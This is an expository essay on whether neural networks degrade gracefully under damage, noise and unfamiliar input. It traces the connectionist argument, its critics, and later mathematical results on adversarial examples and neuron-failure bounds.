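# Do neural networks degrade gracefully? The connectionist claim and the evidence on how learned systems fail

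## The claim that networks degrade gracefully, and the first objections

A system degrades gracefully if its performance falls in proportion to damage or disturbance instead of collapsing suddenly. The opposite is brittleness, a large loss of performance from a small or irrelevant change. In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists argued that neural networks degrade gracefully while conventional programs are brittle, and gave this as one reason to model the mind with networks. Their research programme, connectionism, tries to explain and build intelligence using networks of simple units whose connection strengths are learned. The argument began in psychology, but it now matters to engineering too because most of today's AI systems descend from those networks.

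### Networks and symbolic programs

A unit is a calculating element that holds a single number, its activation. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, which can be positive or negative. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives the usual rule that the influence of one unit on another is the activation of the first times the weight of the connection between them. Most units add up the influences they receive and pass the sum through a simple function, often a threshold or a smooth version of one. In symbols, *a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ), where *a* is an activation, *w* a weight and *f* the function.

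During training, a learning procedure gives the network sample inputs and adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones. After many rounds, the weights hold the system's knowledge and serve the same function as the program in a conventional computer.

The simplest way to store an item in a network is to give it its own unit. A distributed representation instead spreads each item over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. The pattern for "cup" might include units for an upright container, a handle and porcelain, and some of the same units would be active for "jug". Losing one unit then slightly degrades many items without erasing any of them. This intuition is behind much of what connectionists said about damage.

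A symbolic program applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, both written by people. A typical rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". In the simplest version, a condition that almost holds counts as failing. In 1987, Waltz called such systems "inevitably brittle" in *Connectionist Models*, because they fail completely in situations even slightly outside those their rules cover. He saw no way to fix this.

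### The Jets and the Sharks

The best-known statement of the connectionist claim is in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), where McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton illustrate it with a small model of memory. The model stores the name, gang, age bracket, education, marital status and occupation of 27 imaginary gang members, 15 Jets and 12 Sharks. Each possible property, such as "Shark" or "burglar", has a unit. Each person also has an "instance unit", with mutually excitatory connections to the units for that person's properties. Units for mutually exclusive properties, such as "single" and "married", inhibit one another. The instance units also inhibit one another, which keeps the unit for a partly matching person from suppressing the unit for the right one.

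One queries the model by activating some property units and letting activation spread. Activating "Shark" and "twenties" is a query for a Shark in his twenties. Only Ken fits, so his instance unit becomes the most active and then activates his name and other properties.

McClelland and his co-authors compare the network with an index, which lists the records that have each property. An index finds Ken just as well when the cue is correct, but it breaks down when the cue contains an error, and the known ways of recovering lead to a combinatorial explosion. The network needs no recovery scheme because a cue with a mistake still most strongly activates the person it fits best. This is the right person unless the mistake makes the cue fit somebody else better.

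Their table of gang members is small enough to check what that condition amounts to. Art is a Jet in his forties, single, and a pusher. Leaving education aside, the two kinds of lookup give these results:

| Cue | Best fit | Network | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet, forties, single, pusher | Art, 4 of 4 | Art | Art |
| Jet, forties, divorced, pusher | Art, 3 of 4; nobody else above 2 | Art | no record |
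| Jet, forties, single, bookie | Clyde, 4 of 4; Art, 3 of 4 | Clyde | Clyde |

Each faulty cue has one wrong property out of four. When Art's marital status is wrong, the network still finds him, while a strict index finds nobody. When his occupation is wrong, both the network and the index return Clyde, and the network also supplies Clyde's name and history. The outcome depends on which property is wrong and who else is in the gang. Ken is more easily confused with others than Art is. If the cue lists him as a bookie instead of a burglar, four other people match it exactly as well as he does.

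So even this friendly example is not quite a case of performance falling in proportion to disturbance. The activation of the right instance unit does fall by degrees as the cue gets worse, as McClelland and colleagues say. The answer stays right and then switches. A random error may well be harmless, and someone free to choose the error would choose the occupation. (Researchers later built a whole field on choosing the error, under the name of adversarial examples.)

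The model also differs greatly from the networks people usually have in mind when they repeat the claim. It deals with bad input to an intact network, not with damage to the network itself. It gives each person a single instance unit, so it is not distributed in the relevant sense, and removing Ken's unit would remove the only link between his name and his properties. Berkeley (1997) also points out in *Some Myths of Connectionism* that nobody trained the model. McClelland and his co-authors acknowledged its lack of distributed representation and called it a stepping stone towards models with more distributed representations.

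In one simulation, the experimenters left out the fact that Lance is a burglar and then asked the network about Lance. His other properties partly activated several people much like him, all of them burglars, and the network correctly filled in "burglar". The experimenters acknowledge that this could have been wrong, since similar people can have different jobs. A filled-in property appears as an active unit just as a stored one does, so a user who looks only at which properties are most active cannot tell whether a property was stored or guessed.

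### Three claims under one name

"Graceful degradation" has covered at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, use "graceful degradation" to mean that a network still delivers acceptable, though possibly worse, results after units die or connections break. Experimenters test this by removing parts of a trained network and measuring what it can still do. Berkeley uses the same term for imperfect input, with human examples such as reading bad handwriting or following a speaker with a heavy accent. The Jets and Sharks model also concerns imperfect input. Waltz applies the idea to unfamiliar input, claiming that networks can degrade gracefully "for cases not encountered previously".

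Damage alters a network's weights, so it can affect every later answer. Noise alters one input but leaves the weights intact, and the network still stores a right answer. An unfamiliar input also leaves the weights intact, but there may be no stored answer for it. For example, the Jets and Sharks network has no unit for a third gang. If somebody described a member of that gang, the network would return whichever Jet or Shark best matched the other properties. Whether that answer is sensible depends on what the user wanted.

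Berkeley gives an example of how much this last kind of tolerance depends on the training data. A network that has learned about dogs will probably classify a three-legged dog as a dog, and so predict that it barks. If the network is also trained on furniture, and a small stool is the only three-legged object in its training data, it may well class the three-legged dog with the things that do not bark. He adds that a network with too many hidden units (the ones between input and output), trained too strictly, can become a look-up table for its training examples and do no better than chance on anything else. On his account, some networks handle new cases well, but he gives no reason to expect this of networks in general.

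### Failing a little, failing loudly, failing silently

Kulakov and colleagues also distinguish graceful degradation from fault tolerance. A fault-tolerant system keeps working to its full specification when some of its parts fail, whereas a gracefully degrading one gets worse gradually. A server with two power supplies is fault-tolerant but does not degrade gracefully, because it runs normally after losing one supply and stops after losing both. Kulakov and colleagues warn that a network may likewise withstand a limited number of faults and then, past some threshold, abruptly lose performance.

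In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish faults, errors and failures. Roughly, a fault is a defect such as a broken part, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong result the user gets if that state reaches the output. Failures also differ in whether anything signals them.

A system fails most cleanly when it stops. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) described a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* also requires that other processors can detect the halt and that a set part of the storage survives it. Real hardware only approximates this ideal, but engineers work to approximate it because a spare machine can take over from one that has clearly stopped. In a silent failure,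 by contrast, the system produces a wrong result in the same form as a right one, with no signal of error.

Symbolic programs were criticized partly because they stop when the input does not fit, but stopping is close to what the builders of fail-stop processors wanted. When the cue wrongly describes Art as divorced, the index returns nothing. The empty result doesn't answer the query, but it is a useful warning that the cue contains a mistake. The network returns Art, which is what the user wanted, without any sign of the mistake. Symbolic programs do not always signal their failures, though, since the index returned Clyde as readily as the network did.

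Such cases can be compared by how small a disturbance causes the failure, how much performance the system loses, and whether anyone notices. Asking for Art with the wrong occupation does badly on all three, because one wrong property in four loses the entire record and nothing indicates the failure. Connectionists defined graceful degradation as a relation between the size of the disturbance and the size of the loss. That definition doesn't cover whether anyone notices the loss, and a gradual loss may be harder to notice than a sudden one.

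Waltz, himself an advocate, saw this difficulty early. He contrasted connectionist models with associative memories, which store past episodes and look for the nearest one. An associative memory can detect that a new event resembles nothing it has stored, but he thought the connectionist models of the day could not. He also worried about systems made of several networks. If one module were seriously defective, the others might compensate and hide the defect, so the system would usually work well. But it might do much worse than it should on marginal cases, and he thought debugging it looked "quite intractable".

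### Fodor and Pylyshyn: the wrong level, and the missing structure

The most influential attack came in 1988 from Fodor and Pylyshyn, two defenders of the symbolic tradition. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* lists tolerance of damage and noise among the usual arguments for networks, and graceful degradation on unfamiliar tasks as a separate one. Fodor and Pylyshyn reject both, and another of their arguments implies that networks should fail in a quite specific way.

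They say that connectionists are arguing about damage at the wrong level. Whether a system survives the loss of a component depends on how its states are physically laid out, and a symbol need not be stored in a single vulnerable place. A symbolic machine could use memory registers that spread their contents over space, as optical storage can, or even registers made out of networks. A network's units are mathematical entities, so spreading an item over a thousand of them protects it from physical damage only if the units also occupy different physical places. A system that survives damage in one spot may still be vulnerable to another kind of damage, such as a change of voltage.

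This seems right but incomplete. Smolensky himself notes that researchers had almost always run their networks as simulations on digital computers, and a failed memory chip can crash a simulated network just as it can crash a payroll program. But one can also delete units from a simulated network, or rules from a symbolic program, while the computer running it works perfectly, and measure how quickly the results get worse. The comparison between the two doesn't depend on physical layout, and only experiments can settle it.

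Fodor and Pylyshyn concede more about unfamiliar tasks. They argue that a program can activate rules to a degree, depending on how nearly their conditions hold, and that practical expert systems already did something similar with probabilities. A program can also fall back on weak general-purpose methods when no specialized method applies. They admit that the symbolic models of the time handled such cases badly, and suggest the models may not have been sophisticated enough. But they call the connectionist models of the same period "every bit as graceless in their modes of failure". Their one example is a 1986 network by McClelland and Kawamoto, which in their view failed quite unnaturally when given incomplete information. One example is weak support for such a broad claim, although connectionists were not offering much more evidence for theirs.

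Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from the structure of thought. A person who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A symbolic theory explains this easily because both sentences have the same parts and follow the same rules. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn consider, each thought is a separate node, and having one node doesn't guarantee having the other. Similarly, "P and Q" and "P and Q and R" both imply P, but a network could draw either inference without the other. It could handle premises with one, three or five parts and fail on those with two, four or six. They write that, on connectionist principles, gaps in competence "should proliferate arbitrarily".

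They meant this as a refutation, arguing that human minds do not have such gaps and so are not networks of that sort, except perhaps at the level of the hardware. Applied to artificial networks, the argument implies a brittleness that experimenters can test for. A network will succeed on one problem and fail on another that differs from it in no important way. A small change would then have a large effect, and the failure would be hard to anticipate because success on the first problem would be poor evidence about the second.

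### Soft constraints

Smolensky published the fullest connectionist reply in the same year. He objects that the argument from structure applies only to "ultra-local" models, in which one unit stands for a whole proposition. (Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that the difference between local and distributed networks mostly mattered little for their purposes.) In a distributed network, a mental state is a pattern over many units, so it has parts. In an example he borrows from Pylyshyn, subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee.

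The remainder, however, is coffee in the context of a cup. Its features include brown liquid and a burnt smell, but also brown liquid touching porcelain. Starting from a can with coffee leaves a different remainder. Smolensky is happy with this, because the various coffee patterns have a family resemblance and the network therefore processes them in similar ways. But the network will probably treat a pattern from a new context correctly only if it lies close to the familiar ones, and may fail if it lies further off. His answer makes arbitrary gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out, and he says that many difficult problems remained in representing complex structures.

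His positive case rests on a distinction between hard rules and soft constraints. If a hard rule's conditions hold, its conclusion follows, whatever the other rules are. A connection in a network is a soft constraint. A positive weight from one unit to another means that the second should be active if the first is, but other connections can override this. Only the whole set of constraints determines the outcome, and the network settles into the state that satisfies them best.

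He illustrates this with a network that he and Riley first described in 1984. It answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. One group of units represents whether each quantity in the circuit has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Another group, the "knowledge atoms", represents the combinations of changes that the laws of physics allow. Ohm's Law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, is spread over all the knowledge atoms whose combinations obey it, rather than held in a single unit. Smolensky uses the term harmony for how well the state of the whole network fits both the question and the constraints. The units change their values hundreds of times, partly at random, and the randomness shrinks as the network moves towards the state of highest harmony.

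Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer and behaves as if it contained the laws of circuits. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many constraints as it can and breaks Ohm's Law only if it has to, whereas in many systems of formal logic a contradiction among the premises allows any conclusion. Given too little information for a strict rule system to deduce anything, the network still settles on an answer. If time runs short, the chance of a wrong answer rises gradually. Smolensky concludes that the system "isn't brittle the way that symbolic inference systems are", and stresses that nobody added any machinery to achieve this.

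This evidence is suggestive but limited. The model covers a single circuit and its designers put the expertise in by hand, so it shows what well-chosen soft constraints can do, but not whether training will find them. The model's failures are also only sometimes visible. When the information is contradictory, the best state the network can reach has lower harmony than a correct solution would, so a user who checked the harmony value could detect the problem. When there is too little information, several states have the full harmony of a correct solution. The network settles on one of them arbitrarily, and the user can't tell this from the harmony value.

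### What the comparison can prove

Two philosophers thought the comparison mattered less than either side supposed. Berkeley lists "Connectionist systems exhibit graceful degradation" among his myths. The label is slightly misleading, because he accepts that many symbolic systems of the time coped badly with imperfect input and that networks apparently coped better. He disputes the inference that networks are therefore a superior architecture. His first objection, which he credits to Kim Sterelny's 1990 book *The Representational Theory of Mind*, is that someone may at any time write a symbolic system that degrades just as gracefully. He mentions truth maintenance systems, programs that reason effectively from incomplete information, as work already under way. He also argues that even if networks kept this advantage, it would be one property among many, to be weighed against whatever they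 do badly.

The Jets and Sharks example supports them. A short program could go through the 27 records, count how many properties of the cue each one matches, and return the record with the highest count. It would find Art despite the wrong marital status, without being connectionist. But it would lack a feature that McClelland's group and Smolensky both emphasise, which is that tolerance comes as a by-product of how the system works. The programmer has to expect errors in the cue and decide what counts as a near match, whereas in a trained network the learning procedure arrives at some measure of likeness by itself.

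That difference is real, but it has a drawback as well as an advantage. Programmers often fail to foresee odd cases, so a method that doesn't rely on foresight is attractive. But if no one chose the measure of likeness, very possibly no one has examined it, and two inputs that look the same to a person may be far apart by the network's measure. Sterelny and Berkeley seem right that graceful degradation tells us little about which architecture the mind has. But for predicting how actual systems will behave, what people do build and how it fails matter more than what they could build in principle.

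### Why the claim mattered to forecasts

By 2000, people trying to predict the future of computing had taken up the argument. Processor speed for a given price was doubling about every 18 months (Moore's Law), and some forecasters expected machines to match and then overtake human intelligence within decades. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, replied that software was not keeping up. He mainly blamed brittleness, writing that "Software breaks before it bends". He argued that because programs have to be perfect, programmers keep building around old code they dare not change, and this code dominates a system more as the system grows. He wrote that his laptop had become far faster in ten years, yet a program that once indexed its files in an hour now had to run overnight. If hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre, he predicted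 "a planet of helpdesks", where most of humanity would end up maintaining computers.

Lanier doubted that neural networks offered a way out of the trouble with software. Some of his colleagues imagined that Moore's Law would make a network large and fast enough to rewrite its own operating system. He answered that in every known case, the parts of a system that can change quickly cannot change very much. His example was germs, which adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. This is an argument by analogy, with no evidence about how networks fail. He left open whether the trouble with software comes from human error or from the nature of software itself, and said that if the forecasters were at all credible, this was the most important question about the future of mankind.

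Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the forecasters Lanier had in mind, replied the next year in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He first denies that complex software must be brittle, citing the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care. These are fair counterexamples to Lanier. If most of that software was conventional code, as seems likely, they also count against Waltz's view that the brittleness of explicit rules can't be fixed.

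His other answer is the connectionist one. In his own field, pattern recognition, he used "self-organizing" methods, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, which develop their behaviour from data or by trial and selection without a programmer spelling it out. He argues that such methods let a system become more complex "without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logical systems". He says they are not an easy short cut, and he expected the design of intelligent machines to come largely from studying the brain region by region. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, a reply to another sceptic, Kurzweil adds that much criticism of AI is really criticism of expert systems, the hand-written rule programs that had a reputation for failing outside their special field.

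Lanier and Kurzweil were talking about somewhat different problems. Lanier mostly meant that programs are hard to change and hard to connect to one another, while Kurzweil meant that hand-written logic breaks down as it grows more complex. Kurzweil gives no measurements of how self-organising systems fail. He does say that their behaviour is often subtle and that their designers cannot predict it. He counts this in their favour, but it would also make their failures hard to foresee. Lanier's helpdesks depend on users noticing that something has broken. Kurzweil expected hardware equal to the brain to be available for a thousand dollars by 2020, and the software to go with it by around 2030. For the later date, he assumed that software could grow to that complexity without becoming brittle, and learned systems were a large part of his reason for thinking so.

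## Why a network can absorb random disturbance and still fail on a small chosen one

In the Jets and Sharks model, a wrong marital status did no harm, but a wrong occupation brought back the wrong man. Connectionists and their critics seldom distinguished random disturbances from ones that somebody chooses. Average-case robustness is how well a system holds up under random disturbances, while worst-case robustness is how well it holds up under the most harmful disturbance of a given size. A network can have high average-case robustness and very low worst-case robustness, and adding up many small numbers is enough to produce this gap.

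### Deleting weights from a simple memory

For example, a network with 1,000 input units, each set to +1 or −1, might store 50 random patterns. For each pattern, a given output unit should take a particular value, also +1 or −1. The simplest learning rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, sets the weight from input *j* to *w*ⱼ = Σₖ *x*ⱼₖ*y*ₖ, where *x*ⱼₖ is the value of input *j* in pattern *k* and *y*ₖ is the desired output. Every weight depends on all 50 patterns, so this memory is distributed in a way the Jets and Sharks model was not.

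To recall a pattern, the output unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total. The stored pattern contributes +1 in the right direction through each of the 1,000 connections, giving a signal of 1,000. The other 49 patterns contribute 49,000 more terms, each +1 or −1 as if at random. These mostly cancel, and the remainder, called crosstalk, has a typical size of √49,000, or about 221. *Content Addressable Memory Without Catastrophic Forgetting by Heteroassociation with a Fixed Scaffold* (2022) treats the crosstalk as a random walk and uses the normal distribution to estimate the chance of an error. Here the output is wrong only if the crosstalk reaches 4.5 times its typical size in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in a million.

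Suppose that random damage now removes a fraction *f* of the weights. The signal falls in proportion to the connections that survive, as *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories* also finds for sparsely connected memories. The crosstalk shrinks too, but only with the square root. For *n* inputs and *P* patterns, the signal-to-noise ratio is √(*n*(1−*f*)/(*P*−1)), which gives these error rates:

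| Weights deleted at random | Signal-to-noise ratio, 50 patterns | Error per output, 50 patterns | Error per output, 150 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Half | 3.2 | 0.07% | 3.3% |
| Three quarters | 2.3 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| Nine tenths | 1.4 | 7.7% | 21% |

With 50 patterns, the network is a strong case of graceful degradation. Removing half the weights adds almost no errors, and removing more causes no sudden jump. The last column shows that much of this tolerance comes from spare capacity. With three times as many patterns, the undamaged network makes more errors than it does with 50 patterns and half its weights removed. In memories that feed their outputs back in as inputs, overloading also creates stable states that match no stored pattern, which *Learning About Learning* (2026) compares to recalling a random person when shown a familiar face.

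Deleting chosen weights does far more damage than deleting the same number at random. For a given pattern, each connection contributes +1 to the total on average, with a standard deviation of 7. The favourable contributions add up to roughly 3,300 and the unfavourable ones to roughly 2,300, so the signal of 1,000 is the difference between two larger sums. An attacker who deletes the most favourable connections, whose contributions average between 14 and 15, cancels the signal after about 69 deletions, or 7% of the weights. Removing 69 weights at random would raise the chance of an error from about three in a million to about seven in a million.

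The damage would also be hard to spot, because a test score averaged over all patterns and outputs would hardly change. At the same output, the other 49 patterns lose on average a little over a quarter of their signal, but nearly all still produce the correct output. Other output units have their own weights, so they lose nothing.

Choosing which weights to delete can do more than cancel one output. *Learning by dilution in a Neural Network* shows that deletion alone can turn random weights, which store nothing, into a memory. The capacity peaks at about 0.6 patterns per input, when two thirds of the weights have been deleted. Finding the best set to delete is extremely hard in that problem, but in the single-output example above it only requires sorting.

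### The same sum over pixels

The arithmetic is the same when the disturbance is in the input. A linear classifier adds up weighted pixel values and assigns the image to one of two classes by the sign of the total. Suppose every pixel value moves up or down by a small ε. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by ε‖*w*‖₂, where ‖*w*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If each pixel moves in the direction that raises the total, nothing cancels and the total moves by ε‖*w*‖₁, where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

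Both disturbances change every pixel by the same amount. With *n* weights of equal size, the aligned disturbance has √*n* times the typical effect of the random one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is about 388. If a classifier's total for some image is ten times the typical effect of random changes of size ε, those changes will almost never alter its answer, but an aligned change of ε/38 will.

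*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this the standard account of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly, by search, so that a model gets them wrong. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that networks are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They attributed this linearity partly to designers choosing nearly linear units, which are easy to train. They also explained why adding random noise to the training images is a poor defence. The noise has an expected effect of zero on the total, so training rarely includes the kind of change that fools the network. In their experiments, such training left a network about as easy to fool as before.

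The size of the gap depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights. If all the weight is on one pixel, ‖*w*‖₁ equals ‖*w*‖₂ and an aligned change does no more than a random one. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) notes that sparse predictors, which use few of their inputs, can behave differently from the rest. But a classifier that depends on one pixel fails whenever that pixel does. Connectionists recommended spreading the evidence widely to protect against damage and noise. This does protect against random changes, but it also lets an attacker combine many small changes that all shift the output in the same direction.

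### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure a disturbance by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The shortest disturbance that changes the answer points straight at the decision boundary, the surface where the network switches from one class to another. A random disturbance in *d* dimensions has only about 1/√*d* of its length in that direction, so it must be about √*d* times as long to reach the boundary. They prove that this remains roughly true for nonlinear classifiers, which include real networks, if the boundary curves gently enough. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, finds the same √*d* factor for linear classifiers under other kinds of noise, if the weight vector is randomly chosen.

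Fawzi and his co-authors also consider disturbances that are partly random and partly chosen. Suppose an attacker can search for the worst disturbance only among combinations of *m* random directions. The disturbance must then be about √(*d*/*m*) times as long as the worst-case one, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. If *m* is 1% of *d*, it needs to be only ten times as long, which on a large photograph may still be invisible. Average-case and worst-case robustness are therefore two ends of a scale, and even a small amount of choice lets an attacker succeed with a much shorter disturbance than random noise would need.

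Across four combinations of network and image dataset, the measured lengths were within 10% of this prediction on average, for values of *m* down to a hundredth of *d*. This is good evidence that the prediction holds for partly random noise. For purely random noise, the theorem requires a much flatter boundary, and the paper's only evidence of that flatness is pictures of slices through a few boundaries.

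Other results suggest that treating the boundary as flat is too simple. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that if an image lies at distance *r* from a flat boundary, random noise from a ball of radius *R* carries it across with probability at most ½(1 − *r*²/*R*²)^(*n*/2), where *n* is the number of pixel values. For images of 32 by 32 pixels and noise ten times as long as the shortest successful attack, that is about one in ten million. But in experiments on such images, 2,000 random tries at up to that length changed the answer at least once for about 41% of the vulnerable test images. Either the boundaries bend considerably, or the attacks had missed the nearest error and the true *r* was smaller. On larger photographs the figure was only 1.4% or 2.5%, depending on the network. The gap between random and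 chosen disturbances is therefore real and seems to widen with image size, but the formula is not a reliable guide to how large it is.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions within which the output is an exactly linear function of the input. In its strict form, the linear account implies that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that there are more region borders along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This refutes the strict form, but it is weaker evidence against the looser claim that the slopes stay similar from one region to the next, which is all the √*d* argument requires.

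The Sutton result also bears on testing, because a tester who tries random noise may need an astronomical number of samples to find a weakness that an attacker finds in one step by following the network's gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, builds a general theory on this point, separating whether a nearby failure exists from whether a given method can reach it. The paper offers a framework and no measurements, but the distinction is useful. Worst-case robustness, as usually defined, concerns only whether a failure exists, so a network can fail that standard and still be hard for a particular attacker to break.

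### What an error rate in noise implies

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the two kinds of robustness in the opposite direction. They start with a network's error rate on noisy images and derive from it how close the nearest error must be.

Gaussian noise changes each pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of noisy versions of an image that the network gets wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least half of the noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the error rate is 1%, this distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise itself is much longer, with a typical length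 of σ√*n*, where *n* is the number of pixel values (three per pixel). That length is about 5.5 for an image of 32 by 32 pixels and about 39 for one of 224 by 224.

The two lengths differ so much because the noise spreads over all the dimensions. Noise of length 39 has 150,528 components of about 0.1 each, so it moves the image by only about 0.1 along any single direction. If the errors fill everything beyond a flat boundary, and 1% of the noisy images fall beyond it, the boundary must be 2.33 of these steps away. By the theorem, no other shape that contains 1% of the noisy images can be farther from the typical noisy image.

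This result is strong because it assumes nothing about the network. But it applies to images that are already noisy and implies nothing directly about the clean photograph to which the noise was added. For clean images, Ford and colleagues rely on experiments, in which the nearest errors they could find were mostly at about the distance expected if the boundary were flat. The match is only rough for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the flat model predicted a particular mistake at distance 0.246 and a search found it at 0.189, but a search that accepted any wrong answer found one at 0.024. They also report an exception, a digit-reading network that resisted small chosen changes but did no better in noise.

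The bound also rises slowly as networks improve. Cutting the error rate in noise from one in a hundred to one in a million raises it only from 0.23 to 0.48, and even at one error in a trillion it is only 0.70.

### Why people seem to escape

The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it also applies to people, if a person is treated as a fixed rule that assigns labels to images. Yet changes of length 0.23 do not seem to fool people. Spread over a large photograph, such a change amounts to less than a fifth of one brightness step per pixel in an ordinary image file.

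The theorem allows this if people's error rate in such noise is extremely small. For a typical noisy photograph to be safe from every change up to length 5, the rate must be below one in 10⁵⁴⁵. Such a rate may not be absurd, because random grain practically never forms a picture of a dog over a cat, and lapses of attention do not count, since they do not depend on the image. But no experiment could measure a rate that low. The theorem relates a network's errors in noise to its adversarial examples but does not explain why it has either.

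One possible explanation is the high dimension of the input. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable, even for perfect classifiers, if each class spreads thinly enough over the space of possible images. A class can avoid them only if its share of that space shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Photographs may well meet this condition, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like static. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the related proofs for data on a sphere as a warning about geometry that does not rule out robustness on real images.

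There is also some direct evidence that dimension alone is not the cause. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) enlarges images of handwritten digits by an integer factor, which raises the dimension without adding information. The limits on robustness grow with the images. A classifier could shrink each digit back to its original size and be exactly as robust as before, relative to the size of the image, but networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reaches a similar view using a toy problem with two-dimensional images. Many straight boundaries separate the classes equally well, but some tilt so far that they almost touch the data. On this account, the vulnerability comes from which boundary the training picks.

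In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that small chosen disturbances can fool a network because the set of images it confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" has far more dimensions than the set of real photographs of that class. To sample the network's set, they start from random static and adjust the pixels until the network is at least 90% confident. For small images with 3,072 pixel values, the samples from an ordinary network varied along about 3,060 dimensions by one measure and at least 500 by another, while real photographs of a class varied along only 10 to 20. If the network's "cat" set fills nearly the whole space, every image of a dog is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets resisted attacks better, though even the most robust had about 250 dimensions by the first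 measure.

The correlation is interesting, but the comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The low figure describes photographs, and nobody tested which images people would accept as cats. People also recognise grainy cats, and grain pushes an image in every direction. Starting the search from static probably inflates the figures for networks too, although the robust networks scored much lower under the same procedure. Salvatore and his co-authors write that researchers have reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist, and that still seems fair. The √*d* gap and the isoperimetric bound are solid mathematics, but why trained networks make errors so close to ordinary images is unsettled.

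### How many neurons can fail

Formal guarantees exist for damage inside a network, and they again differ between the average case and the worst case. In *When Neurons Fail*, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017) treat each neuron, or unit, as a component that can fail independently, and a crashed neuron outputs zero. They ask how many neurons can crash before the output error exceeds a permitted amount ε, regardless of which neurons crash or what the input is.

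A network with one layer of neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, can lose up to (ε − ε′)/*w*ₘ neurons and stay within the permitted error ε. Here ε′ is the error before any damage and *w*ₘ is the largest weight between a neuron and the output. If the permitted error is 0.10 and the undamaged error is 0.04, the network can lose any 60 neurons when the largest weight is 0.001, but only six when it is 0.01. The bound is tight, because an attacker could remove the neurons with the largest weights and pick an input on which all of them were fully active. If a network only just meets the permitted error before any damage, the bound does not guarantee that it can lose even one neuron.

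In deeper networks, an error passes through every later layer. Each layer can multiply it by up to the number of working neurons, times the largest weight, times the steepest slope of the function each neuron applies to its input. With 100 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.1 and a slope of one quarter, the factor is 2.5, and five more layers could magnify an error almost a hundredfold. If the factor is below one, errors shrink from layer to layer. A neuron that sends arbitrary values is worse than one that stops sending any, and no network can tolerate even one such neuron unless something limits the size of those values.

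These bounds assume the worst at every step, so most real damage will do much less harm. Experiments cannot verify such guarantees because there are too many combinations of failures to test. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, note that a chip with 150 neurons can lose 50 of them in about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways. They also estimate average damage, which is less pessimistic but depends on weights, slopes and depth in a similar way. They recommend small, evenly distributed weights.

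El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, show how much it matters that neurons contribute evenly when they fail at random. Suppose 1,000 neurons contribute equally to an output and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The output then drops by 0.1% on average, and the drop typically varies from that average by about 0.1 percentage points. If the output depends on a single neuron, the average drop is the same, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the output altogether. Their general proof requires rare failures, wide layers, neighbouring neurons that compute similar things, and smooth activation functions. They acknowledge that their approximation fails for rectified linear units, a very common type of activation function with a sharp corner at zero. Ordinary training does not guarantee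 that neurons contribute this evenly, so researchers usually check by removing neurons and measuring what the network loses.

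## Experiments that damage the network itself

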